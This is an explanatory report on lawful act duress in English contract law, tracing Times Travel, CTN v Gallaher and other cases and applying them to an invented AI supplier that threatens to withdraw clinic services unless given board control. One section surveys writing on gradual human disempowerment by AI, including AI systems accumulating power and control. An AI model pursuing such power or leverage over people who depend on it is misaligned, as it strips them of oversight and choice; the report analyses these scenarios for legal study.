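# Lawful act duress and AI systems that threaten to withhold services people depend on

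## What is lawful act duress, and why ask about it in connection with AI?

In English contract law, duress is illegitimate pressure that causes someone to agree to something or pay something, and it lets them undo the bargain. A clear example is a contract signed at gunpoint. Lawful act duress is unusual because the threatened act is itself lawful, such as refusing to renew a contract or to continue selling on credit. English judges have accepted for decades that it can exist, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in 2021, but they have very rarely found it.

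### What duress does to a contract

Duress makes a contract voidable rather than void. A void contract never binds anybody. For example, a contract to sell a painting is void if, unknown to both parties, the painting had already burned. A voidable contract binds both sides unless and until the wronged party chooses to have it undone, which is called rescission. After rescission, the law treats the parties, as far as it can, as if they had never made the contract, so each returns what it received and recovers the rights it gave up.

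A party may seek rescission solely to recover rights it gave up. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), a travel agency had given up its claims to unpaid commission in a new agreement with an airline. It asked for rescission so that it could sue for that commission again. Rescission can also mean losing rights. The agency had shown that the airline broke a side promise connected with the new agreement, but the trial judge made it choose between escaping the agreement and relying on the promise.

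A person also loses the right to rescind by affirming the contract, which means continuing to treat it as binding after the pressure has lifted. Lord Hodge, who wrote for the majority in *Times Travel*, described a Canadian example, *Stott v Merit Investment Corpn* (1988). A manager at an investment firm confronted an employee without warning and required him to sign a promise to pay off a client's debt to the firm. The employee had no chance to see a lawyer and good reason to fear for his job. The Ontario Court of Appeal would have granted him relief for economic duress if his later conduct had not affirmed the contract.

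Economic duress is duress by threats to someone's financial interests, as opposed to their body or their goods. Lord Burrows set out in *Times Travel* what a claimant has to prove, and the other four judges agreed with him on this part:

1. The other party made a threat, or applied pressure, that was illegitimate.
2. The threat or pressure caused the claimant to enter into the contract.
3. The claimant had no reasonable alternative to giving in.

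The threat need not be the only reason for signing, but it must be a "significant cause", a test Lord Burrows quoted from Lord Goff. Some claims fail on this point, as in *Huyton v Cremer* (1999), where Mr Justice Mance found that the pressure had not contributed enough to the agreement for the court to hold it against the party that applied it.

Lawful act duress requires that the person had no reasonable alternative, so someone who had a tolerable way out but preferred the deal cannot claim it. Lord Burrows mentioned a New Zealand businessman who paid a fellow shareholder two million Australian dollars to get the sale of their company through, and later tried to recover the money as paid under duress. It seems he could have kept his shares instead.

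The remaining question is what "illegitimate" means. It covers threats to do something unlawful and some threats to do something lawful, but it is hard to say which lawful threats count. In *Times Travel*, both sides accepted that the threat had caused the agency to sign and that the agency had no reasonable alternative, so the dispute in the Supreme Court was only about whether the threat was illegitimate.

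### From the body to the balance sheet

The old common law recognised duress only where the threat was to life or limb. Courts later accepted threats to goods as well. In *Astley v Reynolds* (1731) a pawnbroker would not give back a customer's silver unless the customer paid more interest than he owed. The customer paid, then sued and recovered the excess, even though he could have gone to court for the silver instead. Lord Burrows cited the case when he noted that the rule about reasonable alternatives seems to be peculiar to economic duress. But judges long confined duress of goods to claims for money already paid, so a person who signed a contract to get his goods back could not rely on it.

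Mr Justice Kerr criticised that limit in *The Siboen and The Sibotre* (1976). He gave the example of a man who signs a lease because someone threatens to burn down his house or slash a valuable picture, and doubted that any court would hold him to it. The case concerned two ships in a falling market. The companies that had hired them said they would go bankrupt unless the owners cut the rates, and the owners agreed. Kerr accepted that economic pressure could in principle amount to duress, but he saw only ordinary commercial pressure here. The owners won on a different ground, that the companies had misrepresented their finances.

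Three years later, in *The Atlantic Baron* (1979), Mr Justice Mocatta found on the facts that a shipyard's threat to break its contract was economic duress. The yard was building a tanker and demanded 10 per cent more on the remaining instalments after the dollar lost value, though it had no right to the increase. The buyer had already hired the tanker out on good terms, needed it, and paid under protest. The buyer still lost, because it waited about eight months after delivery before making its claim, and Mocatta treated the wait as affirmation.

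The House of Lords, then the highest court, considered the subject in *Universe Tankships Inc of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation*, reported in 1983 and usually known as *The Universe Sentinel*. A trade union had blacked a ship, meaning that workers would not handle it. The owners paid money into the union's welfare fund, among other things, to get the ship released, and later sued to recover that payment. They won by three votes to two. The majority held that the union's demand had too little to do with anyone's terms of employment for the law on trade disputes to protect it.

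The lasting part of the case is the judges' account of why duress matters. Earlier judges had spoken of a will so coerced that there was no real consent. Lord Diplock said instead that the victim does consent, but under pressure of a kind "which the law does not regard as legitimate", and so may take the consent back. Lord Scarman dissented on the result, but he too thought that the classic victim has a will and submits on purpose, having realised that there is "no other practical choice". So a court hearing a duress claim mainly judges the pressure. It need not find that the claimant was in a daze or did not understand the document, and most people who give in to a threat understand it very well.

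### Why lawful threats are the hard case

The gunman, the pawnbroker and the shipyard each threatened something that another rule of law already forbade. The union's threat would also have been forbidden without a special protection for trade disputes. In such cases, a judge can borrow the standard from the other rule. Violence and breach of contract are unlawful whatever the judge thinks of hard bargaining.

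When a threatened act is lawful, a court needs some reason other than unlawfulness to treat the threat as illegitimate. Pressure alone can't be that reason, because nearly every bargain involves a threat not to deal. A baker keeps the bread unless the customer pays, a landlord will let the flat to someone else unless the tenant accepts the new rent, and an employee with a better offer may leave unless she gets a rise. Some of these threats put the other side under severe pressure, and people regularly sign contracts because of them. If pressure and dependence were enough for duress, many ordinary contracts could be set aside.

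Peter Birks, a leading scholar of this part of the law, wrote in 1989 that once lawful pressure can count as duress, the only workable test of whether pressure is acceptable is "not positive law but social morality". Judges would then have to decide which pressures offend prevailing standards, which would make them "the arbiters of social evaluation". Birks contrasted this job with applying law that already exists or that Parliament has made. Lord Burrows quoted this account of the difficulty in the UK Supreme Court.

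Others have taken the point further than he did. Jack Beatson, later a judge, wrote in 1991 that a person whom the law permits to do something may generally do it for any reason or none. He admitted that this leaves much objectionable conduct unchecked, but thought it justified because it lets negotiators know where they stand. Graham Virgo would count only unlawful threats as economic duress. He would judge lawful threats by a stricter test of unconscionable conduct, meaning conduct so reprehensible that equity, the body of rules developed by the old Chancery courts, would not let a party profit from it. Paul Davies and William Day went furthest, urging the Supreme Court in 2020 to drop lawful act duress altogether, partly because so few claimants had ever succeeded with it that its loss would matter little.

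If the doctrine almost never applies, it does little good, but it also does little of the damage to commercial certainty that its critics fear, apart from the cost of arguing about it. Lord Burrows pointed out that Birks, after raising his difficulty, went on in the same passage to accept that lawful threats should sometimes count. The difficulty is better read as a warning that a judge in such a case has to distinguish one lawful threat from another without simply consulting his or her own sense of decency.

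### Dependence on AI

Lawful act duress is worth considering in connection with AI because several writers describe people losing control to AI systems with no attack and no broken law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies which keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that let AI systems decide, and that competition will eventually remove the holdouts. They stress that none of this requires "a deliberate scheme or power-grab". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense losses, and traces the loss of control to a series of small decisions that each looked sensible. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), people cede control "because they cannot afford not to". The worry is older than current AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reprints a passage whose writer feared that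 humanity would drift into such dependence on machines that it would have "no practical choice" but to accept their decisions. Lord Scarman described the victim of duress in nearly the same words.

Yet some writers call the same transfer voluntary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, writes that we will "voluntarily grant" AI systems more and more power, and he thinks humans would probably not survive the result for long. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects people to let AI decide for them because it is convenient and its decisions turn out better. Matthew Barnett, who is much more optimistic, predicts in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that AI systems, even ones that do not share human aims, will seek legal rights and trade their labour for property instead of using force. In a comment under Kulveit's 2025 forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he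 suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good. Others dispute the premise. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance and open conflict.

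A transfer can be lawful and peaceful without being meaningfully voluntary, and duress is the part of contract law that deals with such transfers. It does not fit most of what these writers describe, because duress requires a threat or pressure from the other party. When people simply drift into dependence, nobody demands anything of them, however dependent they become. The doctrine becomes relevant when a supplier uses that dependence to pressure its customers. If Jedlička is right that people will resist, this may happen more often than the gradual scenarios suggest, since a supplier has no need to threaten customers who drift along but might threaten those who resist.

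### The clinic example

This report uses the following invented case throughout. A company runs 40 clinics, and an AI supplier handles their booking, prescribing checks and billing. "AI supplier" here means the company that runs an AI system and contracts to provide its services, not the system itself. The supplier may lawfully end the contract on 2 months' notice, but a replacement would take 14 months to put in place. Without the service, the clinics' reserves would last 5 months.

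The supplier now tells the clinic company that it will give notice unless the supplier gets the right to appoint a majority of the board. The directors on a company's board choose its chief executive, approve its budgets and decide which contracts it signs, so whoever appoints most of them controls the company in practice, even if the shareholders keep every share.

Suppose the company refuses, the supplier gives notice the same day, and the clinics start work on a replacement at once. The service stops at the end of month 2 and the replacement arrives at the end of month 14, which leaves 12 months without cover. The reserves pay for 5 of those months, so the money runs out at the end of month 7, 7 months before the replacement arrives. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the replacement costs nothing and the clinics spend none of their reserves during the notice period.

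If the supplier had given 9 months' notice instead of 2, the notice and 5 months of reserves would just have covered the 14 months needed for a replacement. The directors could then have refused, at a painful cost, and carried on. The same would have been true if the replacement had taken only 7 months. But the directors find no lender or buyer in time, so they sign. The supplier has broken no promise and told no lie, and it keeps running the booking system as before.

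## Which lawful threats have led English courts to undo a bargain?

In *Times Travel*, Lord Hodge of the UK Supreme Court counted five successful claims of lawful act duress, the oldest from 1866. In three of them, a creditor hinted that it would prosecute a member of someone's family. In the other two, a party facing a legal claim used the claimant's desperate position to get the claim dropped. *Al Nehayan v Kent* (2018) is arguably a sixth case. The judge there thought lawful act duress had occurred but did not need the point to reach his decision.

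### Threats to prosecute a relative

In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son forged his father's signature on promissory notes (written promises to pay) for large sums. When the bank found out, its representatives put pressure on the father indirectly. They told him that they could not agree to cover up a crime and that the sentence for this one was transportation for life, meaning exile to a penal colony. The father understood the hint, agreed to pay the debt and gave the bank a mortgage over his property to secure it.

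The House of Lords released him for two separate reasons. An agreement to stifle a prosecution is illegal, whether or not anyone applied pressure to get it. The bank had also obtained this agreement by undue influence, an equitable ground for setting aside a contract where one person has improperly pressured or dominated another.

*Kaufman v Gerson* (1904) showed that the second reason was enough by itself. A man had misappropriated money, and his wife promised to repay the victim, who agreed in return not to prosecute him. Both parties had their permanent homes in France, and expert witnesses said the agreement was valid in French law, so the argument from illegality failed. The Court of Appeal still refused to enforce the promise, because the victim had coerced the wife by threatening her with the dishonour of her husband and children. One judge called the means "unjust and immoral".

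In the third case, *Mutual Finance v John Wetton & Sons* (1937), Joseph Wetton got a lorry on hire purchase with a guarantee from the family company, on which he had forged the signatures. His father and his brother Percy knew nothing about it. The finance company's representative then asked for a genuine guarantee. He knew Percy already feared that prosecuting Joseph would kill their father, who was seriously ill, and he used that fear by stressing how serious the matter was for Joseph. Percy signed for the company, but Mr Justice Porter set the guarantee aside. He thought the rule covered anyone who signed mainly to prevent a prosecution, as long as the other side knew this and intended it.

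Porter still held the old view that duress meant violence or threats of violence, so he relied on undue influence instead, as the House of Lords had done in 1866. Lord Burrows explained in *Times Travel* why judges now treat the three cases as duress. Undue influence typically involves a relationship, such as one of trust, in which one person stops judging matters independently of the other. The father, the wife and the brother had no such relationship with the people threatening them. They feared for a relative's liberty and the family's name, not for a business, so these are not cases of economic duress either.

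Reporting a forgery is lawful, and the creditors in these cases had lost money. If the bank had gone straight to the police or sued the son, the father would have had no complaint. But the father owed the bank nothing, because the signature was not his. The bank used the threat of a criminal trial, which is supposed to serve the public, to make him pay someone else's private debt. Lord Hodge similarly described the wrong as using knowledge of a crime to get a personal benefit from the criminal or a close relative.

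### Threats used to get out of a claim

The other two cases are commercial, and in both the threatened party signed away a legal claim. The first is *Borelli v Ting* (2010), which the Supreme Court spells *Borrelli*. It was decided by the Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from Bermuda, among other places. The threatened parties were the liquidators of Akai Holdings, the Bermudan parent of an electronics group. In January 1999 the group reported assets of more than US$2 billion, but Akai collapsed later that year owing over US$1 billion more than its assets were worth.

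Liquidators wind up a failed company and recover what they can for its creditors. Akai's liquidators had very little money for this, and the company's books for the last three years were missing. Their best hope was a scheme to sell Akai's listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange to another firm, which would raise about HK$46.6 million. Shareholders with three quarters of the votes cast, by value, had to approve the scheme.

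James Ting, Akai's former chairman and chief executive, controlled two companies that held 5.2 per cent of the shares, enough to block the scheme at the shareholders' meeting. He had a legal duty to help the liquidators but had evaded their questions for years. When the chairman of the meeting rejected his companies' voting papers because of a formal defect, Ting, who was in Shanghai, had somebody in Hong Kong type backdated board resolutions and forge his signature on them. He later got a messenger to swear that the documents were genuine.

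The liquidators asked the Bermuda court to disallow the votes, and nobody suggested to the Privy Council that the application would have failed. But the buyer could withdraw if the scheme was not approved by 31 December 2002. Two judges stood down after objections from Ting's side, and a third broke her arm. With no hearing possible in time, the liquidators made a deal on 30 December. Ting dropped his opposition in return for their promise not to sue him and to stop investigating possible claims against him, and the money arrived the next day.

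In 2005 the liquidators gained access to documents seized by the Hong Kong police and concluded that Ting had taken large sums from Akai. They later claimed that he had misappropriated about HK$407.8 million. Ting relied on the agreement, but the Privy Council held that he could not, because he had obtained it by illegitimate means. He had withheld his help, opposed the scheme only to deprive the investigation of funds, and supported his opposition with forgery and false evidence. In withdrawing that opposition, he did only what he should have done at the start.

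Ting also argued that the liquidators had waited too long, since they had kept the agreement for years after the pressure ended. The Privy Council disagreed. The liquidators had done nothing to make him believe that they accepted the agreement, and they had waited only until they had evidence of large misappropriations. Ting further argued that nobody could now reverse the share scheme, so the two sides could not be put back where they started. The judges thought it unacceptable to let him keep his waiver on the ground that his own conduct was hard to undo.

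The second commercial case is *Progress Bulk Carriers v Tube City* (2012), usually called *The Cenk K* after the ship, the *Cenk Kaptanoglu*. On 2 April 2009 the owners agreed to carry a cargo of scrap metal from the Mississippi to China, loading between 15 and 21 April. On 7 April they hired the ship out to someone else without telling Tube City, the charterer. *Commercial Bargaining*, an account of the case by the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual, reports that the owners admitted they were in the wrong and promised a substitute ship that could load at the end of April, along with compensation for any loss. Tube City relied on these promises and did not look for a ship elsewhere.

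The owners eventually offered a ship called the *Agia*, which would not arrive until 7 or 8 May. Tube City's Chinese buyers agreed to a later shipment, but only if the price fell by US$8 a tonne. The owners took only US$2 a tonne off the freight, which left Tube City to lose US$6 a tonne. Tube City told them it would keep its right to claim damages. On 28 April the owners made a final offer to supply the *Agia* at the US$2 discount, but only if Tube City waived all its claims. By then the market was falling quickly, charges for delay were increasing, and Tube City risked breaking its contract with the buyers. It accepted under protest.

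A majority of the arbitrators set the waiver aside for economic duress. The owners appealed to the High Court, arguing that they had threatened nothing unlawful and had just taken advantage of the market. Mr Justice Cooke dismissed the appeal. The owners' breach had caused the problem, and their assurances had then kept Tube City from solving it another way. This is a clear example of manoeuvring, which means deliberately weakening the other party's position before making the demand. If a shipowner with no earlier dealings with Tube City had offered the *Agia* on the same terms, the deal would probably have been an ordinary hard bargain.

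### Were the last two threats really lawful?

Both commercial cases involved a lot of unlawful conduct, so it is not obvious that they are examples of lawful act duress. Lord Burrows thought they were, because he looked only at the threat that directly led to the signature. In *The Cenk K*, this was the threat not to supply the *Agia*. The arbitrators had not found that the owners were bound to supply it, so a refusal would not have broken any contract. The owners' earlier breach only gave them the opportunity to make the threat. Lord Burrows treated *Borrelli* the same way. Ting had used forgery earlier, but the liquidators finally signed because of the prospect of further delay, which Lord Burrows thought a minority shareholder was legally free to cause.

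Nigel Jones, the barrister for the airline in *Times Travel*, argued that both were really cases of unlawful act duress, and that lawful threats should never count unless they amount to the crime of blackmail. Lord Burrows said that this argument had "some attractions", and parts of Cooke's judgment support it. Cooke said that a past unlawful act can itself amount to illegitimate pressure. He thought it would be very odd if a threat to break a contract could be duress but an actual breach, followed by conduct that left the victim with no choice, could not. Lee's journal article *Compromise and Coercion* describes the duress in Cooke's case as founded only "in part" on a lawful threat.

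Lord Burrows's reading fits *The Cenk K* well, where the owners could refuse to send the *Agia* without breaking any further obligation. It is less convincing for *Borrelli*, because Ting still had a duty to help the liquidators, and his companies were voting with a motive that would have led a court to disallow their votes. It is hard to call his opposition lawful when it survived only because no judge was free to rule on it. If *Borrelli* belongs with the unlawful threats, then *The Cenk K* is the only one of the five cases in which a business escaped a contract because of a lawful commercial threat.

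The label would make little difference to the liquidators or to Tube City, who could point to serious wrongdoing either way. It matters more to someone who can complain only of a lawful threat, because if both decisions rest on the earlier wrongdoing, they offer that person little help.

### The comparison with blackmail

Another reason Lord Burrows accepted that lawful threats can be duress was that the criminal law already punishes some of them. Under section 21 of the Theft Act 1968, a person commits blackmail by making an "unwarranted demand with menaces" in order to gain something or cause someone a loss. Menaces are threats. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that he has reasonable grounds for it and that the threat is a proper way to back it up. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

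For example, suppose a man learns of a colleague's affair and asks for £5,000 to keep quiet about it. It is no crime to tell the colleague's wife or to ask for money, but combining the two is blackmail unless he believes that he has good grounds for the demand and that the threat is a proper way to press it. Now suppose a shopkeeper tells a thief to pay for what he took or she will call the police. If she honestly believes both things, her demand is not blackmail. Both threaten to reveal something true, so the difference is in what they ask for and why. Lord Burrows thought it would be very odd if the civil law of duress ignored lawful threats when the criminal law does not.

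Lord Atkin said in *Thorne v Motor Trade Association* (1937) that the ordinary blackmailer usually threatens to do something he has "a perfect right to do", so he has to justify his demand for money rather than the threat. Lord Scarman later quoted this in *The Universe Sentinel* to explain how a lawful threat could be duress, and all five judges in *Times Travel* agreed that a court should concentrate on the demand.

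In *Thorne*, the trade association that made the demand won. It kept a stop list of traders who had broken its rules, and a trader on the list could expect to lose his supplies. The association could let him pay a fine instead. The House of Lords held that this was not a crime under the law as it then stood. According to a journal note, *Tort—Interference with Trade* (1938), the judges found that the association had reasonable and probable cause for the demand. *Thorne v Motor Trade Association*, a summary written for law students, points out that the result might have been different if the fine had been extortionate.

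The best-known statement that demands need justifying comes from *Thorne v Motor Trade Association*, where the threat was to cut off supplies and the demand was justified. In a July 1937 exchange about the case in the UK Parliament, a minister explained that two courts had apparently reached conflicting decisions on the subject and that the case was meant to settle the disagreement. An MP wanted a new law to reverse the result, but the minister saw no need for one.

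Lord Burrows warned that the comparison with blackmail can become circular. If a claimant shows that a threat was illegitimate because it was blackmail, the threat was a crime and therefore unlawful, so the case is no longer an example of lawful act duress. To decide whether it was blackmail, a court would also have to consider whether the threat was a proper way to back up the demand, which is very close to asking whether the threat was illegitimate.

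His solution was for a court to assume that nobody has committed blackmail, look at the threatened act by itself, and then ask whether the demand was justified. He rejected Jones's argument partly because Jones wanted to count blackmail as a kind of unlawful means, which makes the reasoning circular again.

The comparison shows that someone with a right to act may still do wrong by demanding something in return for not acting. It does not establish which demands are wrong in business, where people routinely charge for their cooperation. Lord Burrows accepted that a demand made out of commercial self-interest is generally justified, so a claimant with a commercial complaint has to show why its case is an exception.

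### What the winners had besides a weak position

In all five cases, someone had done something wrong before the threat, and the person making the threat used that wrong to get the promise, which makes the demands hard to defend. In the family cases, a relative had committed a crime, and creditors demanded money from family members who had not taken it. In the two waiver cases, the threatening party had done the wrong itself and wanted to avoid the consequences. Ting wanted to end an investigation that he had a duty to assist, and the shipowners wanted to be free of the compensation they had promised.

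Comparing Ting with Mr Murphy, the New Zealand shareholder who made his partners pay him extra before he would agree to the sale of their company, shows why this matters. Murphy owned 6.2 per cent of the company, slightly more than Ting's share of Akai. In *Dold v Murphy* (2020), the New Zealand Court of Appeal let him keep the money, although it called his behaviour opportunistic. Like Ting, he had blocked a valuable deal to benefit himself. But he had not forged anything or evaded any duty, and he wanted only a better price for his own shares.

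From the winning cases, Lord Hodge drew two categories of reprehensible conduct, while Lord Burrows drew a narrower test based on whether the threatening party honestly believed in its legal position. But none of the five claimants won because of dependence alone. The three family cases did not involve commercial dependence. The liquidators and Tube City were desperate, and the Privy Council said Ting had the liquidators "over a barrel", but in each case the court relied on how they had become desperate. Lord Hodge said neither decision supports treating a lawful threat to end a contract as illegitimate on its own.

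The closest thing to an exception comes from the law of salvage, which deals with payment for rescuing ships. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), a ship's captain in an emergency had to accept a tug captain's extortionate price for help, and the court drastically reduced the claim. The ship's captain's need seems to have mattered a great deal. But this was not a duress case, and Lord Hodge noted that the decision may depend on special rules of maritime law.

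The clinic company also has little choice but to agree, but nothing in its supplier's conduct resembles Ting's forgery or the shipowners' broken assurances. The supplier is also demanding something new, seats on the board, rather than trying to escape an old claim. To win on these five cases, the company would have to find earlier misconduct by the supplier, such as false assurances that kept the company from arranging a replacement sooner.

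## What did the courts decide when a sole supplier threatened to stop supplying?

In two leading English cases, a business that depended on one supplier gave in when the supplier threatened to withdraw something it had a legal right to withdraw, and both times the business lost in court. The first case was about £17,000 worth of stolen cigarettes. In the second, *Times Travel*, the Supreme Court settled the present law, although its judges disagreed about whether the result would have been different if the supplier had been dishonest.

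### The stolen cigarettes

CTN Cash and Carry ran warehouses in six Lancashire towns and bought cigarettes from Gallaher, apparently the only distributor in England of popular brands such as Silk Cut and Benson & Hedges. The companies had no long-term supply contract, so each order was a separate sale that Gallaher could refuse. Gallaher could also withdraw CTN's credit at any time.

The Court of Appeal described the dispute in *C.T.N. Cash and Carry Ltd v Gallaher Ltd* (1993). In November 1986 the manager of CTN's Preston warehouse ordered cigarettes from Gallaher. A Gallaher employee put the Burnley warehouse's address on the delivery note by mistake, and the driver took them there. Gallaher agreed to move them to Preston on 28 November, but robbers stole the whole consignment on the 27th. Gallaher then delivered a new consignment to Preston, and CTN paid for it.

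Gallaher also sent CTN a bill for the stolen cigarettes. Gallaher still owned them at the time of the robbery, but it thought CTN had to bear the loss. It was wrong, though the trial judge found that it honestly believed this. CTN rejected the bill, and the dispute continued until late 1988 or 1989, when a Gallaher representative told CTN's financial director that there would be no more credit unless CTN paid. CTN paid because it thought losing credit would be worse, and sued to recover the money in September 1989. The companies kept trading until January 1991, when CTN held back £17,000 from its last payment. If CTN had paid the bill under duress, it could set the £17,000 against the money Gallaher owed it.

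CTN's barrister, Hilary Heilbron, argued that Gallaher had no legal basis for its demand and had made the threat solely to get the money. Losing credit would have seriously jeopardised CTN's business. She lost before the trial judge and again in the Court of Appeal, where Lord Justice Steyn gave the main judgment and relied on three features of the case:

1. The dispute was between two trading companies dealing at arm's length, meaning that neither had any special duty to look after the other. Gallaher was in a sense a monopolist, but Steyn said that controlling monopolies was a matter for Parliament.
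2. Gallaher could lawfully refuse to sell to CTN for any reason or none. If it could stop selling altogether, it could certainly stop selling on credit.
3. Gallaher honestly believed that CTN owed it the money. Steyn called this "critically important".

Steyn also worried that if CTN won, companies that had settled a dispute in good faith could reopen it whenever they fell out. Negotiators would find it harder to know which threats they could safely make, since judges would ask whether their conduct was socially acceptable even when nobody claimed it was unlawful. He thought commercial law should encourage fair dealing, but that it was a mistake for it to "set its sights too highly".

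He said that lawful act duress might be relatively rare between businesses, and might be particularly hard to establish against someone who honestly thought their demand was valid, but he deliberately refrained from saying "never". He also pointed out that the case involved neither a protected relationship nor a supplier dealing with a consumer.

The other two judges agreed, but one of them, Sir Donald Nicholls, was uneasy about the result. By the time of the appeal, Gallaher knew that CTN had never owed it the money but still refused to return it. Sir Donald wondered whether CTN might have a claim in unjust enrichment, the branch of law that makes people return benefits they have no good legal reason to keep. Casemine's *CTN Cash and Carry v. Gallaher*, a summary of the case, reports that CTN did not pursue this claim in the appeal. Gallaher's later discovery that it had been wrong therefore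 did not help CTN, because only its honesty at the time of the threat mattered.

Gallaher won partly because it acted honestly, so a dishonest supplier might have lost. Steyn did not have to decide whether it would, but that was the central question in *Times Travel*.

### An agency that depended on one airline

Times Travel was a travel agency in Birmingham, run by a father and son. Almost all its business was selling tickets on Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline that then flew directly between the UK and Pakistan. The airline could end the contract at the end of any month with at least a month's notice. The agency's barrister accepted in the UK Supreme Court that the contract was one-sided and that the agency had taken the risk of relying on a single airline without legal safeguards.

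By 2011 travel agents were complaining that the airline had not paid them commission. One sued in February 2011, and 30 more in October 2012. Times Travel believed it had similar claims, but it stayed out of these lawsuits under pressure from the airline.

On 14 September 2012 the airline gave its UK agents notice that their contracts would end on 31 October, and offered to reappoint them on new terms. On 17 September it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would have put the agency out of business if it had lasted much longer. The contract allowed both steps. On 24 September the agency signed the new agreement and regained its tickets. The father had seen a draft earlier that month and asked to take a copy away so that he could read it carefully, discuss it with his son and get legal advice, but the airline refused.

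In the new agreement the agency gave up all its claims for past commission. There were three:

- The largest was for basic commission of 9 per cent on ticket sales between late 2010 and October 2012, worth about £1.2 million before interest.
- A claim for extra commission from 2008 onwards was worth very roughly £250,000 to £300,000.
- The smallest, worth about £57,000, was for commission on the part of the ticket price that covered fuel.

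### Three courts

Mr Justice Warren tried the case in 2017, together with a similar claim by another agency, Nottingham Travel. In his judgment, which the National Archives publish as *Times Travel (UK) Ltd Nottingham Travel (UK) Ltd v Pakistan International Airlines*, he treated the notice of termination as a disguised threat. The letter that ended the old contract also offered a new one, so the airline plainly did not want to lose its agents. The new terms were materially the same except that the agents gave up their claims. The judge rejected some of the airline's explanations, such as its concerns about financial risk.

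Warren decided that the airline owed the 9 per cent commission, but he accepted that the airline genuinely believed it had replaced this commission in October 2010 with a system in which agents bought tickets at a 7 per cent discount. He rejected the claim for extra commission, although he thought it had been arguable. The fuel claim was so strong that he felt sure the agency could have won it without a full trial.

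Warren considered several factors in deciding whether the pressure was illegitimate, including whether the airline had acted in good faith and whether the agency had a practical alternative. He also adopted a textbook's suggestion that a lawful threat may be improper if the demand goes well beyond what is normal or legitimate in business. He found that the airline had subjected Times Travel to economic duress.

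Nottingham Travel lost its duress claim, even though it had signed the same kind of agreement after the same kind of notice. The High Court's *Nottingham Travel (UK) Limited v Pakistan International Airlines Corporation* (2025), which concerned a later dispute over what the airline owed under the 2012 agreement, explains why. The airline had promised Nottingham Travel whatever terms the agents who were suing might obtain. Warren thought this promise "effectively eliminates the objectionable element" of the agreement, because Nottingham Travel had not really given up its past claims for nothing. So even the one judge who found duress did not treat the pressure alone as enough, and also considered what the airline obtained by it.

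The airline appealed against the decision in favour of Times Travel and won in 2019. Lord Justice David Richards held that when the pressure is lawful, a demand made in good faith cannot amount to duress, even if the person making it has no reasonable grounds for the belief behind it. In *Economic duress* (2019), the solicitor Jonathan Cary summarised the decision as meaning that, broadly speaking, a threat not to enter into a contract can be duress when the pressure is applied in bad faith.

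Richards preferred honesty to reasonableness as the dividing line because whether someone believed something is a fact that a court can find from evidence, while what counts as reasonable in a commercial dispute is much less certain. He also saw no basis for stopping a company from using an unrestricted legal right to pursue a lawful aim in good faith. Like Steyn, he left the control of monopolies, including the airline's, to statute.

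Richards's approach made the burden of proof very important. On the fuel claim, Warren had found that the agency had not proved bad faith and the airline had not proved good faith. The airline's barrister had accepted that the purpose of the notice was to make agents lose their claims. Warren said people might disagree about whether this showed bad faith, and he did not think he had to decide. Richards thought the agency's failure to prove bad faith should have ended the matter. As the law firm Wiggin reported, he said the airline did not have to prove its good faith.

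All five judges in the Supreme Court dismissed the agency's appeal in August 2021. Lord Hodge wrote for himself and three others, and Lord Burrows wrote separately.

### What all five judges rejected

The judges accepted that commercial self-interest usually justifies a demand, so most of the argument was about exceptions. They rejected three ways of identifying these exceptions that would have made it much easier for a dependent business to win.

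The agency's barrister, Philip Shepherd, asked the court to weigh a range of factors in each case, as the Supreme Court had done in a recent decision about illegal contracts. Lord Burrows answered that judges had adopted that method to replace old rules that produced bad results. Lawful act duress had no such rules to replace because the law was still at an early stage, and he wanted to develop it in small steps.

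The judges also rejected a general duty of good faith, under which a court would ask whether a negotiator's behaviour was commercially unacceptable. Many countries have such a duty in their contract law, but English law deals with particular kinds of unfairness one at a time. Lord Burrows thought a general duty would be a radical change, unlikely to be worth the uncertainty.

Unequal bargaining power is not a reason to undo a contract between businesses, even when one of them is a monopolist. Lord Hodge said that a monopoly supplier may refuse to deal, or may impose terms that the weaker party thinks harsh, such as a premium for agreeing to a sale. He cited cases going back to 1855 for the view that Parliament should regulate such power where the trader is not otherwise acting unlawfully.

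The rule that monopoly alone is not duress has some justification beyond tradition. A judge in a duress case normally sees only two companies and one contract, not the rest of the market, and can undo the bargain but cannot set a fair price for the next one. If the court had set aside Times Travel's contract simply because the agency depended on the airline, the airline could still have declined to renew it. Rescission would still have been valuable to Times Travel, which wanted over £1 million for past work, but a business that needs the supply to continue would gain less from winning.

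### Lord Hodge and reprehensible conduct

Lord Hodge based his test on the five claims that had succeeded. His first category covers the threats to prosecute a relative. His second covers *Borrelli* and *The Cenk K*, where someone facing a legal claim used illegitimate means to manoeuvre the claimant into giving it up.

Lord Hodge thought the common law had borrowed the standard of unconscionable conduct from equity, which intervened only in specific kinds of situation, such as when someone abuses a relationship of trust or exploits a person who is poor, ignorant or unwell. He therefore denied that his test would let judges strike down whatever they found immoral. He said the boundaries of lawful act duress were not fixed, but that courts should extend the doctrine cautiously, especially between businesses.

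Times Travel's claim failed this test. The airline had given notice, cut the agency's allocation and told it to accept or reject the new terms. Lord Hodge called this a hard-nosed use of monopoly power. The airline had not forged documents, as Ting had in *Borrelli*, or misled the agency with assurances, as the shipowners had misled Tube City in *The Cenk K*. Lord Hodge also noted that the airline honestly believed it had a defence to the claims, but he made clear that the agency would have lost even without this finding.

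Lord Hodge gave three reasons for not extending duress to a supplier that uses its strength to extract a payment it knows the other company does not owe. First, he could find no principle to support the extension. A customer tricked into paying a false debt can sue the supplier for deceit. But a customer in CTN's position knows the debt is false, and pays because the supplier has the power to cut off supplies it needs. The supplier could have used the same power to demand the money openly as the price of future dealings.

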